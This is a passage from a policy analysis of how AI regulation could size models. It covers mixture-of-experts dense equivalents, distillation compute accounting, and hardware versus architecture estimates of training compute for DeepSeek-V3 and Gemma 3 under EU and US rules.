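Later work supports the general pattern but does not settle on a conversion. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) fits the same kind of formula to new models but defines sparsity differently. At every compute budget, sparser models reached a lower loss, and the best design had more total and fewer active parameters. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) separates the two counts more directly, for example by varying the active parameters from 116 million to 829 million while holding the total at 907 million. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) reviews the earlier studies and finds that their conclusions differ, although all of them identify the total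 count, the active count or both as mattering most.

*Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) examines when adding experts changes only the constants in a scaling law and when it changes the exponents. This matters to a regulator because a given design would have one conversion factor at every size if only the constant in front of the size term changed. If the exponents change, as they do in Ludziejewski's formula, the factor has to change with the model.

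### DeepSeek-V3 by each method

The table collects the results, with the credit *w* that each one implies for idle parameters.

| Method | Equivalent dense size | Credit for idle parameters, *w* |
|---|---|---|
| Active count alone | 37 billion | 0 |
| Effective parameter count (2022) | 53–58 billion | 0.12–0.16 |
| Joint scaling law (2025) | 79–90 billion | 0.26–0.31 |
| Geometric mean | 158 billion | 0.5 |
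| Efficiency leverage (2025) | 390–440 billion | 0.81–0.85 |
| Total count alone | 671 billion | 1 |

Excluding the two plain counts, the highest figure is about eight times the lowest. Whether DeepSeek-V3 is larger than Llama 3.1 405B depends on the method, and the range for efficiency leverage includes values both above and below Llama's 405 billion parameters.

A regulator could estimate the compute needed to train DeepSeek-V3's dense equivalent on the same 14.8 trillion tokens. With that many tokens, a dense model would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP at about 113 billion parameters. The first two formulas put DeepSeek-V3's dense equivalent below that size, while the geometric mean and efficiency leverage put it above. DeepSeek-V3's actual training compute was 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the threshold.

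### How the answer depends on data and task

Better experiments might narrow this range, but not to a single number, because the equivalent dense size of the same design can vary with how its developer trains it. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) shows this with very small models. Mixture-of-experts models with 10 million active parameters did worse than dense models with the same active count when both were trained on 200 million tokens, but better when both were trained on 4 billion. At 200 million tokens, their equivalent dense size was therefore below even their active parameter count.

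More data can also lower the equivalent dense size. In Ludziejewski's formula with 32 experts, cutting DeepSeek-V3's training data from 14.8 trillion tokens to 740 billion would increase its equivalent dense size from 90 billion to 131 billion parameters. At 14.8 trillion tokens, the part of the loss that depends on data is already small for both dense and mixture-of-experts models, so a mixture-of-experts model gains less from its advantage in that part. This too is an extrapolation, but it shows that a conversion table would need to include the amount of training data as well as total and active parameters.

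A mixture-of-experts model's equivalent dense size also depends on how often its training data is repeated. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that mixture-of-experts models overfit more than dense ones when they see the same data repeatedly, learning the particular texts at the expense of general patterns. The experiments used models with about 80 million to 1 billion active parameters. A developer that reuses text because it has run short would therefore gain less from a model's idle parameters than one with plenty of new text.

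The comparison also depends on whether the models are trained with the same compute or on the same number of tokens. Ludziejewski and colleagues found that a mixture-of-experts model can beat a dense model with the same total parameter count when both get the same training compute, because it uses less compute per token and can therefore train on more tokens. Its equivalent dense size can thus exceed its total parameter count at equal compute, though it is usually smaller than that count at equal tokens.

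The equivalent dense size also depends heavily on the task. For factual recall, the total parameter count is a better guide than the active count. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested 41 open-weight mixture-of-experts models on factual questions. Total parameters explained 67 per cent of the variation in their scores, and active parameters explained 41 per cent. A mixture-of-experts model scored about as well as a dense model with the same total, or slightly better. On this measure, DeepSeek-V3 is equivalent to a dense model of roughly 671 billion parameters, which is its total count.

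Idle parameters seem to help less with tasks that require reasoning. Abnar and colleagues compared models with the same loss and found that the sparser ones did worse at reading comprehension, though not at language understanding or world knowledge. They suspect that the sparser models do too little computation per token. If so, a model could compensate by writing out more steps before it answers. On school mathematics problems, a mixture-of-experts model from the Qwen1.5 family gained more accuracy from each extra word of working than expected for its number of active parameters. This is only one model, but sparse models' disadvantage may be smaller among today's reasoning models, which write long chains of working.

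Even the best-matched pair of models has similar scores only on average. Across all of Tian and colleagues' benchmarks, Ling-mini-beta scored 45.5 and the dense model with 6.1 billion parameters scored 44.0. But on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, Ling-mini-beta scored 35.7 and the dense model 48.0, while on one coding test Ling-mini-beta led by 51.8 to 35.4. A regulator worried about a particular danger, such as help with cyberattacks, would therefore get a different equivalent size from one worried about general knowledge.

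### Could a rule include a conversion?

A rule could include a formula, and the geometric mean of the total and active parameter counts is the best candidate, mainly because it is simple. A developer knows both counts before training begins, and anyone with the same counts gets the same answer. The result also happens to fall near the middle of the range for DeepSeek-V3. But the formula would be a convention about how much weight to give idle parameters, and there is little evidence that a weight of one half is right for every design.

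Even this formula needs a legal definition of the active count. Raschka advises checking whether a published figure includes shared experts, dense layers, embeddings and the output layer, because conventions vary. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) counts only the routed experts, so it leaves out attention as well. By that definition, DeepSeek-V3 would have about 20 billion active parameters instead of 37 billion, and its geometric mean would drop from 158 billion to about 117 billion.

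An equivalent dense size would need a wide error band. For DeepSeek-V3, a factor of three in each direction, or about 53 to 470 billion, covers the results of all the usable formulas. Covering factual recall as well requires a factor of more than four. These bands come from one model, and sparser designs probably need wider ones. Trinity Large, with 400 billion total and 13 billion active parameters, has a geometric mean of 72 billion. If the credit for its idle parameters is as uncertain as it is for DeepSeek-V3, from 0.12 to 0.85, its equivalent dense size could be about 20 to 240 billion, a twelvefold range.

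Training a dense counterpart and comparing the two would reduce the uncertainty directly, but this is far too expensive for large models. A dense model with 158 billion parameters would take about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train on DeepSeek-V3's data, over four times as much as DeepSeek-V3 itself. A regulator could instead ask a developer to train several pairs of small dense and mixture-of-experts models on its own data and extrapolate the results to larger models. This would remove some differences between the published studies, such as their choice of data and expert size, but it would still depend on extrapolation, where the studies' formulas diverge most.

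Outsiders would also struggle to check the figure for a closed model. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) compares how well models remember famous texts. If a mixture-of-experts model remembers them clearly better than a dense model of known size, it must have more total parameters than that model. In tests on 16 open-weight models, this lower bound never exceeded the true total, but it fell short by such varying amounts that the paper finds "no obvious multiplier" for converting one to the other. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* uses factual questions to estimate the total count itself, and is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.6. Neither method reveals the active count, which the geometric mean also requires.

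If equivalent dense size is uncertain by a factor of three in either direction, a threshold of 100 billion could clearly classify only models with a geometric mean below about 33 billion or above 300 billion. DeepSeek-V3 and Trinity Large would both fall in between. For light duties, the law could include such models, since missing a dangerous one is worse than requiring some unnecessary paperwork. For heavier duties, the regulator would need other evidence, such as tests of what the model can do.

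## How should a distilled model be sized?

Gemma 3 27B is a dense model, so its total and active parameter counts are the same. It is still difficult to size because part of its ability comes from computation in a different model, its teacher. A regulator can leave that computation out, add some or all of it to Gemma's own, or ignore how the developer made the model and size it by its performance. Depending on the size of the teacher, this choice can determine whether Gemma falls above or below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

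### Forms of distillation

Gemma 3 learned by soft distillation, which means matching the teacher's probabilities. Developers often combine this with ordinary training. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, use a weighted sum:

error = (1 − *λ*) × error on the actual next token + *λ* × mismatch with the teacher's probabilities

The student learns nothing from the teacher when *λ* is 0 and learns only from the teacher when *λ* is 1. The teacher has to run once on each training token, which takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter. The developer can store the resulting probabilities and train other students on them.

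The teacher can also generate text, which the student trains on like any other text. Researchers often call this hard distillation, though *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for learning from the teacher's single most probable answer. The student's developer needs only the text, so a rival company's model can serve as the teacher. Each token the teacher generates takes about the same 2 FLOP per active parameter, and developers often discard much of the text.

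In on-policy distillation, the student generates an answer and learns from the probability that the teacher assigns to each token in that answer. The developer cannot compute these probabilities in advance because they depend on what the student generates.

Finally, a developer can train the teacher and the student at the same time. The teacher already runs a forward pass on each token for its own training, so providing its probabilities to the student takes almost no extra compute.

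### When distillation beats ordinary training

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured when soft distillation is worth its cost. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. In one set of experiments they fixed the teacher and traded the student's size against its amount of data within a constant compute budget. In another they fixed the student and varied the teacher in the same way. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities, so that nothing else would blur its effect. The fitted formula for the student's loss is

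*L*ₛ = *L*ₜ + *L*ₜ^(−*c*₀) × [1 + (*L*ₜ / (*d*₁ *L*₀))^(1/*f*₁)]^(−*c*₁*f*₁) × (*A* / *N*ₛ^*α* + *B* / *D*ₛ^*β*)^*γ*

*L*ₜ is the teacher's loss, *N*ₛ and *D*ₛ are the student's parameters and training tokens, and *L*₀ is the loss the same student would reach through ordinary training. The other letters are fitted constants. The last bracket shrinks as the student grows or trains for longer, so a huge student with unlimited data would reach the teacher's loss. The factors before it grow as the teacher improves, because a very good teacher is harder for a small student to imitate. Beyond some point, improving the teacher therefore makes the student worse. The formula's predictions were within about 1 per cent of the measured losses.

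If a teacher already exists, distillation gives a lower loss than ordinary training up to a certain amount of student compute, which rises with the student's size. Beyond that amount, ordinary training does at least as well. If the compute budget must also cover training the teacher, and the only goal is one student, ordinary training is always better. Distillation is worthwhile when the teacher has other uses, such as serving customers or teaching a whole family of models. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports a similar result from a small experiment. When the teacher's forward passes were counted, distillation was less compute-efficient than ordinary training for two of the three teachers.

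Distillation therefore mostly reuses earlier computation, and a low figure for the student can leave out a large amount of computation done elsewhere. Busbridge and colleagues also worked out the best way to divide a compute budget that covers training the teacher, running it and training the student. For students above about 10 billion parameters and budgets above about 10²⁵ FLOP, each should get roughly a third. A regulator who counted only the student's training would then miss about two thirds of the total.

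The formula cannot show how much Gemma gained, because Gemma was trained on 14 trillion tokens, 27 times the largest data set in the study. Research from 2026 also suggests that the benefit depends on more than the teacher's loss. Lu and Liu trained 24 teachers, with 0.7 to 8 billion parameters, on 10 to 300 billion tokens. They used each to teach a student with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 50 billion tokens. Most teachers helped, including some that were smaller than the student and had seen less data. A teacher of the student's own size, trained on 300 billion tokens, improved the student's results on 15 benchmarks by an average of 4.3 per cent over ordinary training, while a teacher with 8 billion parameters and the same amount of data improved them by only 2.8 per cent.

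The teacher's loss predicted how well the student handled text like its training data, which is what Busbridge and colleagues measured. But it did not predict the benchmark results well, and those are closer to what a regulator cares about.

*Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested on-policy distillation on mathematics problems, using all 25 teacher-student pairings of five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The largest student scored 77.7 per cent with the smallest teacher, which scored no more than about 41 per cent itself, and 87.3 per cent with a teacher of its own size. The smallest student scored 37.7 per cent with the largest teacher and 40.8 per cent with a teacher of 3 billion parameters. In the fitted formula, the student's remaining error is nearly proportional to the teacher's, and making the teacher larger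 than the student brings no further benefit. Among teachers with equal scores, smaller ones taught better.

These results apply to one family of models and one subject, but they cover a kind of training that the earlier formula leaves out. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that existing distillation laws concern pre-training on fixed text.

### Which computation should count?

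Busbridge and colleagues divide the full cost of a distilled model into three parts. With the usual approximations for large models, it is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N*ₛ × *D*ₛ + 2 × *N*ₜ × *D*ₛ + 6 × *N*ₜ × *D*ₜ

The first term is the compute for training the student, the second is for generating the teacher's outputs for the student, and the third is for training the teacher on *D*ₜ tokens. For a mixture-of-experts teacher, *N*ₜ is the number of active parameters.

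For the 10²⁵ threshold, the European Commission tells providers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes compute used to generate private synthetic data, meaning text or other material that a model has produced for training. A provider that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 has to count the compute for all 100. Publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt because a provider may be unable to tell it from other public data. The Commission also exempts the training of "parent model(s) used in distillation". It does not mention the compute used to produce the teacher's probabilities, but the general rule seems to cover it, and none of the listed exemptions fits.

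Erben and colleagues, the outside experts who wrote for the Commission's research centre, would instead count a computation if it updates the model's parameters directly or produces training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Their examples include a teacher's probabilities, which they call soft labels. They would not count synthetic data that a developer could reuse for other models, because they see generating it as closer to building a data set than to training. They acknowledge that Recital 111 of the AI Act names synthetic data generation among the activities to count.

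| Computation | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probabilities | Probably counts, under the general rule | Counts |
| Private text written by the teacher | Counts, with discarded samples | Does not count if reusable |
| Public text written by the teacher | Does not count | Does not count if reusable |
| Training of a finished teacher | Does not count | Does not count |

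Erben and colleagues leave out synthetic text for two practical reasons. One developer may keep a tenth of what a model writes and another a hundredth, so the same amount of text can represent very different amounts of compute. The Commission solves this problem by counting discarded samples. Also, a company that trains on the output of a rival's closed model cannot know how many operations each token took. UltraFeedback, a public data set for teaching models what people prefer, drew on 17 models, many of them closed, with no published compute figures.

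But their distinction between probabilities and text is hard to defend. When a teacher processes a fixed body of text, its probabilities don't depend on the student, so the developer can store them and use them again to train another student. If reusability is the test, these probabilities belong in the same category as synthetic text. Only on-policy distillation clearly produces output that depends on the student's current state. The Commission's approach is more consistent because it treats both probabilities and synthetic text as contributions to the model's capabilities.

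Pruning means deleting parts of a larger model and retraining the rest, often with the original as teacher. The Commission's guidelines require a provider that builds on existing parameters to include the compute used to train them, so a pruned model's total would seem to include all of its parent's training compute. Oddly, the total for a student trained from scratch on the same parent's outputs would include none of it, because of the Commission's exemption for parent models.

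One argument for including the teacher's training compute is that the student could not have learned what it did without it. If the developer never releases the teacher, that compute may otherwise not count towards any model on the market, a gap companies could exploit. But counting it in full would add the same training run to every student's total. Dividing it among the students would avoid this, but each student's total would then fall whenever the developer made another one.

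A full count can also rank students in the wrong order. In Lu and Liu's experiment, the formula above gives about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP for the student whose teacher had 8 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. It gives 3.7 × 10²¹ FLOP for the student whose teacher had 1.7 billion parameters and the same training data, yet that student improved more. Counting the compute used to train the student and to generate the teacher's outputs seems the best compromise. The developer runs the teacher for the student's benefit and can measure the compute this takes, at least when the teacher is its own model.

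### Gemma 3 27B under each rule

Suppose that Gemma's teacher had 100 billion active parameters, trained on 14 trillion tokens, and ran once over each of Gemma's training tokens. These figures are invented for the sake of the arithmetic. The three quantities are then:

- training the student: 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as before
- running the teacher: 2 × (100 × 10⁹) × (14 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- training the teacher: 6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (14 × 10¹²) ≈ 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

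Counting only the student's training gives 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission's general rule and Erben and colleagues' test both give 5.1 × 10²⁴, about half the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Adding the teacher's training gives 1.35 × 10²⁵, which exceeds the threshold. With the same amount of data, Gemma would exceed the threshold under this full count if its teacher had more than about 69 billion active parameters. If the count included the teacher's outputs but not its training, the teacher would need more than about 276 billion.

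The two European approaches give different counts when the teacher generates training text. Suppose that one trillion of Gemma's training tokens came from this teacher and that Google DeepMind kept one sample in ten. Generating the full ten trillion tokens would take 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly as much as training the student. The Commission would count all of this compute if the text stayed private and none of it if the text was publicly accessible. Erben and colleagues would count none of it in either case.

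The American laws count the original training run and later modifications, and their definitions do not mention a teacher. Gemma's figure is therefore 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP on the most natural reading, although a regulator could argue that a teacher running alongside the student is part of the same training run.

New York's original bill covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's own compute cost exceeded $5 million. Erben and colleagues estimate that 10²⁵ FLOP costs roughly $7 million, so $5 million would buy about 7 × 10²⁴. At that price, Gemma's own training would have cost about $1.6 million, too little for the bill to cover it. Including the cost of generating the teacher's outputs would have brought the total to $3.6 million with the invented teacher, and above $5 million with a teacher of more than about 170 billion active parameters. The amended law no longer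 contains the clause, so it covers a distilled model only if that model itself exceeds 10²⁶ operations, however powerful its teacher is.

The clause had the advantage that a developer needed to know only whether the teacher was a frontier model, not exactly how much compute it had used. But it would have treated a student that learned a little from such a teacher the same as one that learned almost everything from it.

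### Sizing by performance

A regulator could avoid these questions by asking how large an ordinary model would have to be to perform as well as the distilled one. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, propose a procedure for this:

1. Train six small reference models, with 5 million to 828 million parameters, on varying amounts of data. Measure their error in predicting the correct answers to benchmark questions, and fit error = *a* / *N*^*α* + *b* / *D*^*β*.
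2. Fit an S-shaped curve that converts this error into a benchmark score. Most of the small models score no better than chance, so this step uses larger, fully trained models.
3. Take the score of the model in question and work backwards, from score to error and from error to size. The result is the number of parameters that a reference model trained on one trillion tokens would need for the same score.

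Xiao and colleagues call this number the effective parameter size. Dividing it by the actual parameter count gives the model's "capability density". They calculated the density of 29 open models from five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Llama 1, released in February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while Gemma 2 9B, from 2024, reached about 3. The highest density available doubled about every 3.3 months, a twelvefold increase per year. Tsinghua University's account of the "Densing Law", proposed by Sun Maosong's team, gives a doubling time of 3.5 months for the period up to April 2025.

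Xiao and colleagues compared several distilled or pruned models with the larger models they came from, and only Gemma 2 9B was denser than its original. They suspect that developers trained the smaller models too little. A law therefore could not simply multiply every distilled model's parameter count by the same factor.

If Gemma 3 27B had the same density as Gemma 2 9B, its effective size would be about 81 billion parameters. If density had instead kept doubling every 3.3 months in the eight and a half months between the two releases, its effective size would be about 480 billion. Both figures are hypothetical, but the gap between them shows how little we can infer about a particular model from the general trend.

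Even a proper measurement would mix the effects of distillation and more data. The reference models train on one trillion tokens, while Gemma trained on 14 trillion. An 81-billion-parameter reference model would need only about 4.9 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a fifth of Gemma's training compute. A small model can therefore have a high density just because its developer trained it for a long time, and Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the rise in density to larger and better data sets. This may be why density has grown faster than training efficiency. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of training efficiency, in which the compute needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months.

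The calculation also fails for very strong models. If a score reaches the top of the S-shaped curve, the error is undefined. If the error falls below *b* / *D*^*β* for one trillion tokens, even an infinitely large reference model could not match it. Harder benchmarks would help for a while, but each change of benchmark could change the sizes calculated for older models. Xiao and colleagues warn that some developers tune models to the benchmarks. They also tested only base models, before post-training, which produced much of Gemma 3's improvement over Gemma 2.

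Effective size also depends on the ability being measured. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* examined 100 open models with known release dates and found no significant improvement over time in factual recall for a given number of parameters. The measured trend was a tenth of what the densing law would predict. Benjamin and Lawrence, in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, judged about 9 per cent of the questions ambiguous or wrong, but the absence of a trend held up in every check they ran. They argue that this result does not refute the densing law in general, because the law was never meant to cover factual recall. They also call the densing law paper "very suspect", without explaining why. If distillation follows the same pattern, Gemma could match a much larger model in mathematics while knowing no more facts than other models with 27 billion parameters.

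### Numerical precision

Storing parameters with fewer bits can reduce a model's effective size without changing its parameter count. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites estimates that models store 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. A 16-bit parameter has ample room for that and a 4-bit parameter has just enough, but a 1-bit parameter can hold at most 1 bit. A 27-billion-parameter model stored at 1 bit per parameter could therefore hold at most as many facts as an ordinary model with about 7 to 14 billion parameters.

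Whether training compute reflects lower precision depends on the rule. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. This makes sense when comparing 32-bit and 16-bit training, since Erben and colleagues report only a marginal difference in ability for the same number of operations. For BitNet, a design with 1-bit parameters, they suggest that the 6 in the 6 × *N* × *D* rule could fall to as little as 0.16, based on energy use. A BitNet model with Gemma's parameter and token counts would then come to about 6 × 10²² FLOP instead of 2.3 × 10²⁴, putting it below even the EU's lower threshold of 10²³.

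## How is training compute counted, and how well does it track capability?

A developer can calculate training compute from the chips used for training or from the model's design. For DeepSeek-V3, careful use of either method gives between 3.3 × 10²⁴ and 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while plausible guesses and mistakes give anything from 2 × 10²⁴ to 6 × 10²⁵. Judging a model's capability from its training compute is harder. Lawmakers chose compute as a proxy for capability, but newer ways of training and running models have weakened the link between the two.

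### Two ways to count

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

*C* = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the number of operations per second a chip could perform in theory, and utilisation is the share of that speed it achieves in practice. Erben and colleagues put utilisation at 20 to 60 per cent for language models. Chips fall short of their peak speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data or for earlier calculations to finish.

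The architecture method counts the operations that the model's design requires:

*C* = operations per pass × number of passes

A pass here means a forward and a backward pass together. The 6 × *N* × *D* rule is a short version of this method.

A developer can use the architecture method before training begins, because it needs only the design and the planned amount of data. A cloud company that rents out chips can use the hardware method without knowing either, which is one reason Erben and colleagues prefer it for regulation. The hardware method also covers any training technique. But it can't show how many operations each technique used, so it fits badly with rules that count some activities and exempt others. Detailed records are also hard to keep, because in a cluster of 100,000 chips some hardware fails about every half hour. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators accept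 averages instead of a log for every chip.

### DeepSeek-V3 by both methods

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives a total of 2.788 million H800 chip-hours for training, or 1.0 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds. Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours, teaching the model to handle longer passages took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. The European Commission uses a peak of 989 trillion operations per second for the H100, and the H800 has the same peak. If DeepSeek's chips had run at that speed throughout, they would have performed 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

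An outsider who knew only the chip-hours would have to guess the utilisation. At 20 per cent, the estimate is 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and at 60 per cent it is 6.0 × 10²⁴. The peak speed is also uncertain, because 989 trillion FLOP per second applies to 16-bit arithmetic. Using the 8-bit peak doubles both estimates and puts the higher one, now 1.2 × 10²⁵, over the threshold. The highest estimate is six times the lowest, although all of them use the same chip-hours.

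DeepSeek has since reported its utilisation in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) as 38.9 or 43.7 per cent of the 16-bit peak, depending on how attention is counted. Each token only needs comparing with the tokens before it, so half of the full grid of token pairs is unnecessary. The lower figure excludes that half and the higher one includes it. Applying these percentages to all the chip-hours gives 3.9 × 10²⁴ and 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Combining them with the 8-bit peak instead would double both estimates, so a utilisation figure can't be interpreted without the peak speed it refers to.

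The architecture method's 6 × *N* × *D* rule gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training. Zhao and colleagues count about 250 billion operations per token, including the necessary attention, compared with 222 billion under the rule. That raises the estimate to 3.7 × 10²⁴. Using total instead of active parameters in the rule would give 6.0 × 10²⁵, six times the EU's threshold. This mistake is easy to make because the Commission uses the total number of parameters in its version of the formula. The Commission restricts the formula to "some dense large language models" but gives no worked version for mixture-of-experts models.

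| Method | Assumption | Training compute, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, 16-bit peak | 20 to 60% utilisation | 2.0–6.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Hardware, 8-bit peak | 20 to 60% utilisation | 4.0–12 × 10²⁴ |
| Hardware, DeepSeek's own utilisation | 38.9 or 43.7% of 16-bit peak | 3.9 or 4.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Architecture, 6 × *N* × *D* | 37 billion active parameters | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Architecture, with attention | 250 billion operations per token | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
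| Architecture, wrong count | 671 billion total parameters | 60 × 10²⁴ |

For pre-training alone, the hardware method with the lower utilisation figure also gives 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, but this does not independently confirm the architecture method's result, because the utilisation figure already depends on the architecture count. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips processed about 273 billion tokens a day, or 1,540 per second on each chip. Multiplying by the architecture count of 250 billion operations per token gives 3.85 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on each chip, which is 38.9 per cent of the peak.

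The chip-hours do provide a separate check on the amount of data. At 273 billion tokens a day, 14.8 trillion tokens would take 54 days, or 2.67 million chip-hours, almost exactly what DeepSeek reports. An outside calculation in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) also comes close, using general formulas to predict 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours.

### How closely the methods agree

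Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models for which Epoch AI had enough information to use both. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. One set of estimates accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in the other (regression R² = 0.897).

The R² may overstate the methods' reliability near a threshold. When models differ enormously in compute, two rough methods can agree on which ones are large and still disagree about whether a particular model is over the threshold. The standard deviation is more useful here. A gap one standard deviation above the average is a factor of about 2.1, so some pairs of estimates for the same model are probably far enough apart to fall on opposite sides of a threshold.

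Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both estimates and that the regulator use their geometric mean, the square root of their product. If one estimate is 1.4 times the other, the mean is within about 18 per cent of the lower one. (An annex to the same study calls for the harmonic mean instead. With a gap of 1.4 the results are nearly the same, but with a sixfold gap the geometric mean is 43 per cent higher, so a law would have to specify one.)

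Averaging reduces the effect of choosing one method over the other, but it doesn't correct a mistake in either estimate. If DeepSeek had used its total parameters in one estimate and its measured utilisation in the other, the geometric mean would have been 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, wrongly putting the model above the EU's threshold. Comparing the estimates is more useful. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance, and in this example the gap is fifteenfold.

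### What the EU counts

The European Commission lets providers estimate training compute by any method, as long as they document their assumptions and believe the result to be accurate within 30 per cent. A model reported at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10²⁵. The margin is also tight compared with the typical gap between methods. If one estimate is 1.4 times the other, whether the second falls within 30 per cent of the reported figure depends on which one the provider reports, because the higher estimate is 40 per cent above the lower, while the lower is 29 per cent below the higher.

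The Commission counts operations regardless of their precision, so DeepSeek's use of 8-bit arithmetic saved chip-hours and money but did not reduce its operation count. The hardware formula in the guidelines uses the chips' peak speed without specifying a precision, which makes the doubling error described above possible.

The same model can have two correct training compute figures, because what providers count depends on the threshold. For the threshold of 10²³ FLOP, which helps decide whether a model is general-purpose, they count only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, they count cumulative training compute, which also includes activities such as generating private synthetic data.

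Besides public synthetic data and the training of a teacher model, the Commission lists these exemptions from cumulative training compute:

- tests that don't improve the model, such as evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave)
- research that helps only through what people learn from it, including failed experiments in generating data
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score another model's answers during training
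- repeating calculations to save memory

The last exemption complicates the hardware method, because a developer that takes utilisation from the chips' actual activity will include repeated calculations and has to subtract them. The exemption for auxiliary models covers training them but does not mention running them. A reward model that grades millions of answers contributes to the capabilities of the model that learns from the grades, so running it probably counts under the Commission's general rule.

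Running a model during training can take far more compute than updating its parameters. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to choose each move and only 10¹¹ to learn from it, according to Erben and colleagues. They would count both steps. Counting only the learning step would miss more than 99 per cent of the compute.

The rule for counting combined models can also change the total tenfold. If a developer trains ten models with 10²⁵ FLOP each and joins them into one mixture-of-experts model, the total is at least 10²⁶ FLOP under the Commission's rule for existing parameters. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten, for a total of 10²⁵ FLOP, because joining models does not add up their abilities. They admit that a developer could use their rule to hide compute.

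### The case for training compute

*Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest argument for using compute and lists six advantages.

Training compute roughly tracks risk. More compute predictably lowers a model's loss, and models with a lower loss tend to be more capable. A more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it or if it pursues goals its developer did not intend. People also rely on it more, so its failures matter more. Compute is easy to measure, and unlike a benchmark it doesn't go out of date. Developers also can't easily avoid it, because with a given design and training method, cutting compute makes the model worse.

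The other advantages are practical. A developer can estimate compute before training, early enough to protect the model against theft during training, and can know the figure before release. A cloud company can help check it without access to trade secrets. Training cost also rises with compute, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies. Heim and Koessler, using assumptions they call optimistic, put the cost of 10²⁵ FLOP at about $7 million, as do Erben and colleagues. DeepSeek's estimate of $5.6 million for DeepSeek-V3 implies about $14 to $17 million for 10²⁵ FLOP. The compute that a dollar buys has been doubling roughly every two years, so a fixed threshold gradually reaches smaller companies.

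They compare compute with ten alternatives, including parameter count, loss, capability evaluations and number of users. They rate compute's correlation with risk as medium, below the medium-to-high rating for evaluations. But they rate compute high for being easy to measure, hard to circumvent and verifiable by outsiders. No alternative rates high on all three and is also available before training. These ratings are the two authors' own judgements, which they describe as a first pass.

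Heim and Koessler acknowledge that the connection between compute and risk is weak. Compute predicts loss, loss predicts capability and capability predicts risk, each imperfectly, so the errors accumulate. In a hypothetical example where each step has a correlation of 0.8 and depends only on the step before, the correlation between compute and risk would be about 0.5. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend using compute only as an initial filter. A model above the threshold would get closer attention, including evaluations, and the safeguards it needs would depend on the results.

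This arrangement deals well with harmless models above the threshold, because evaluations can clear them, but it does nothing about dangerous models below the threshold, which nobody has to evaluate. How often dangerous models fall below the threshold depends on how much capability developers can add without much training compute.

### Small amounts of compute with large effects

According to a 2025 article by Epoch AI and co-authors from Google DeepMind, pre-training compute made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act, and was a reasonable guide to capability. Developers have since added reasoning training, a form of post-training in which a model learns to work through problems at length, often by trial and error.

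The article compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which had additional reasoning training and could generate more reasoning before answering. Scores rose from 48 to 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50 to 95 per cent on the hardest MATH problems. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training used less than a tenth as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, but OpenAI has not confirmed this estimate or that o1 is based on GPT-4o.

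DeepSeek provides firmer evidence. It trained R1-Zero, a reasoning model, with about a fifth of the compute it had used to pre-train the base model. The model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 10 to 71 per cent. Adding a fifth to DeepSeek-V3's training compute would raise it from 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still well below the EU's threshold. Gains in other subjects may be smaller, because mathematics has answers that a computer can check, which makes it unusually well suited to this kind of training.

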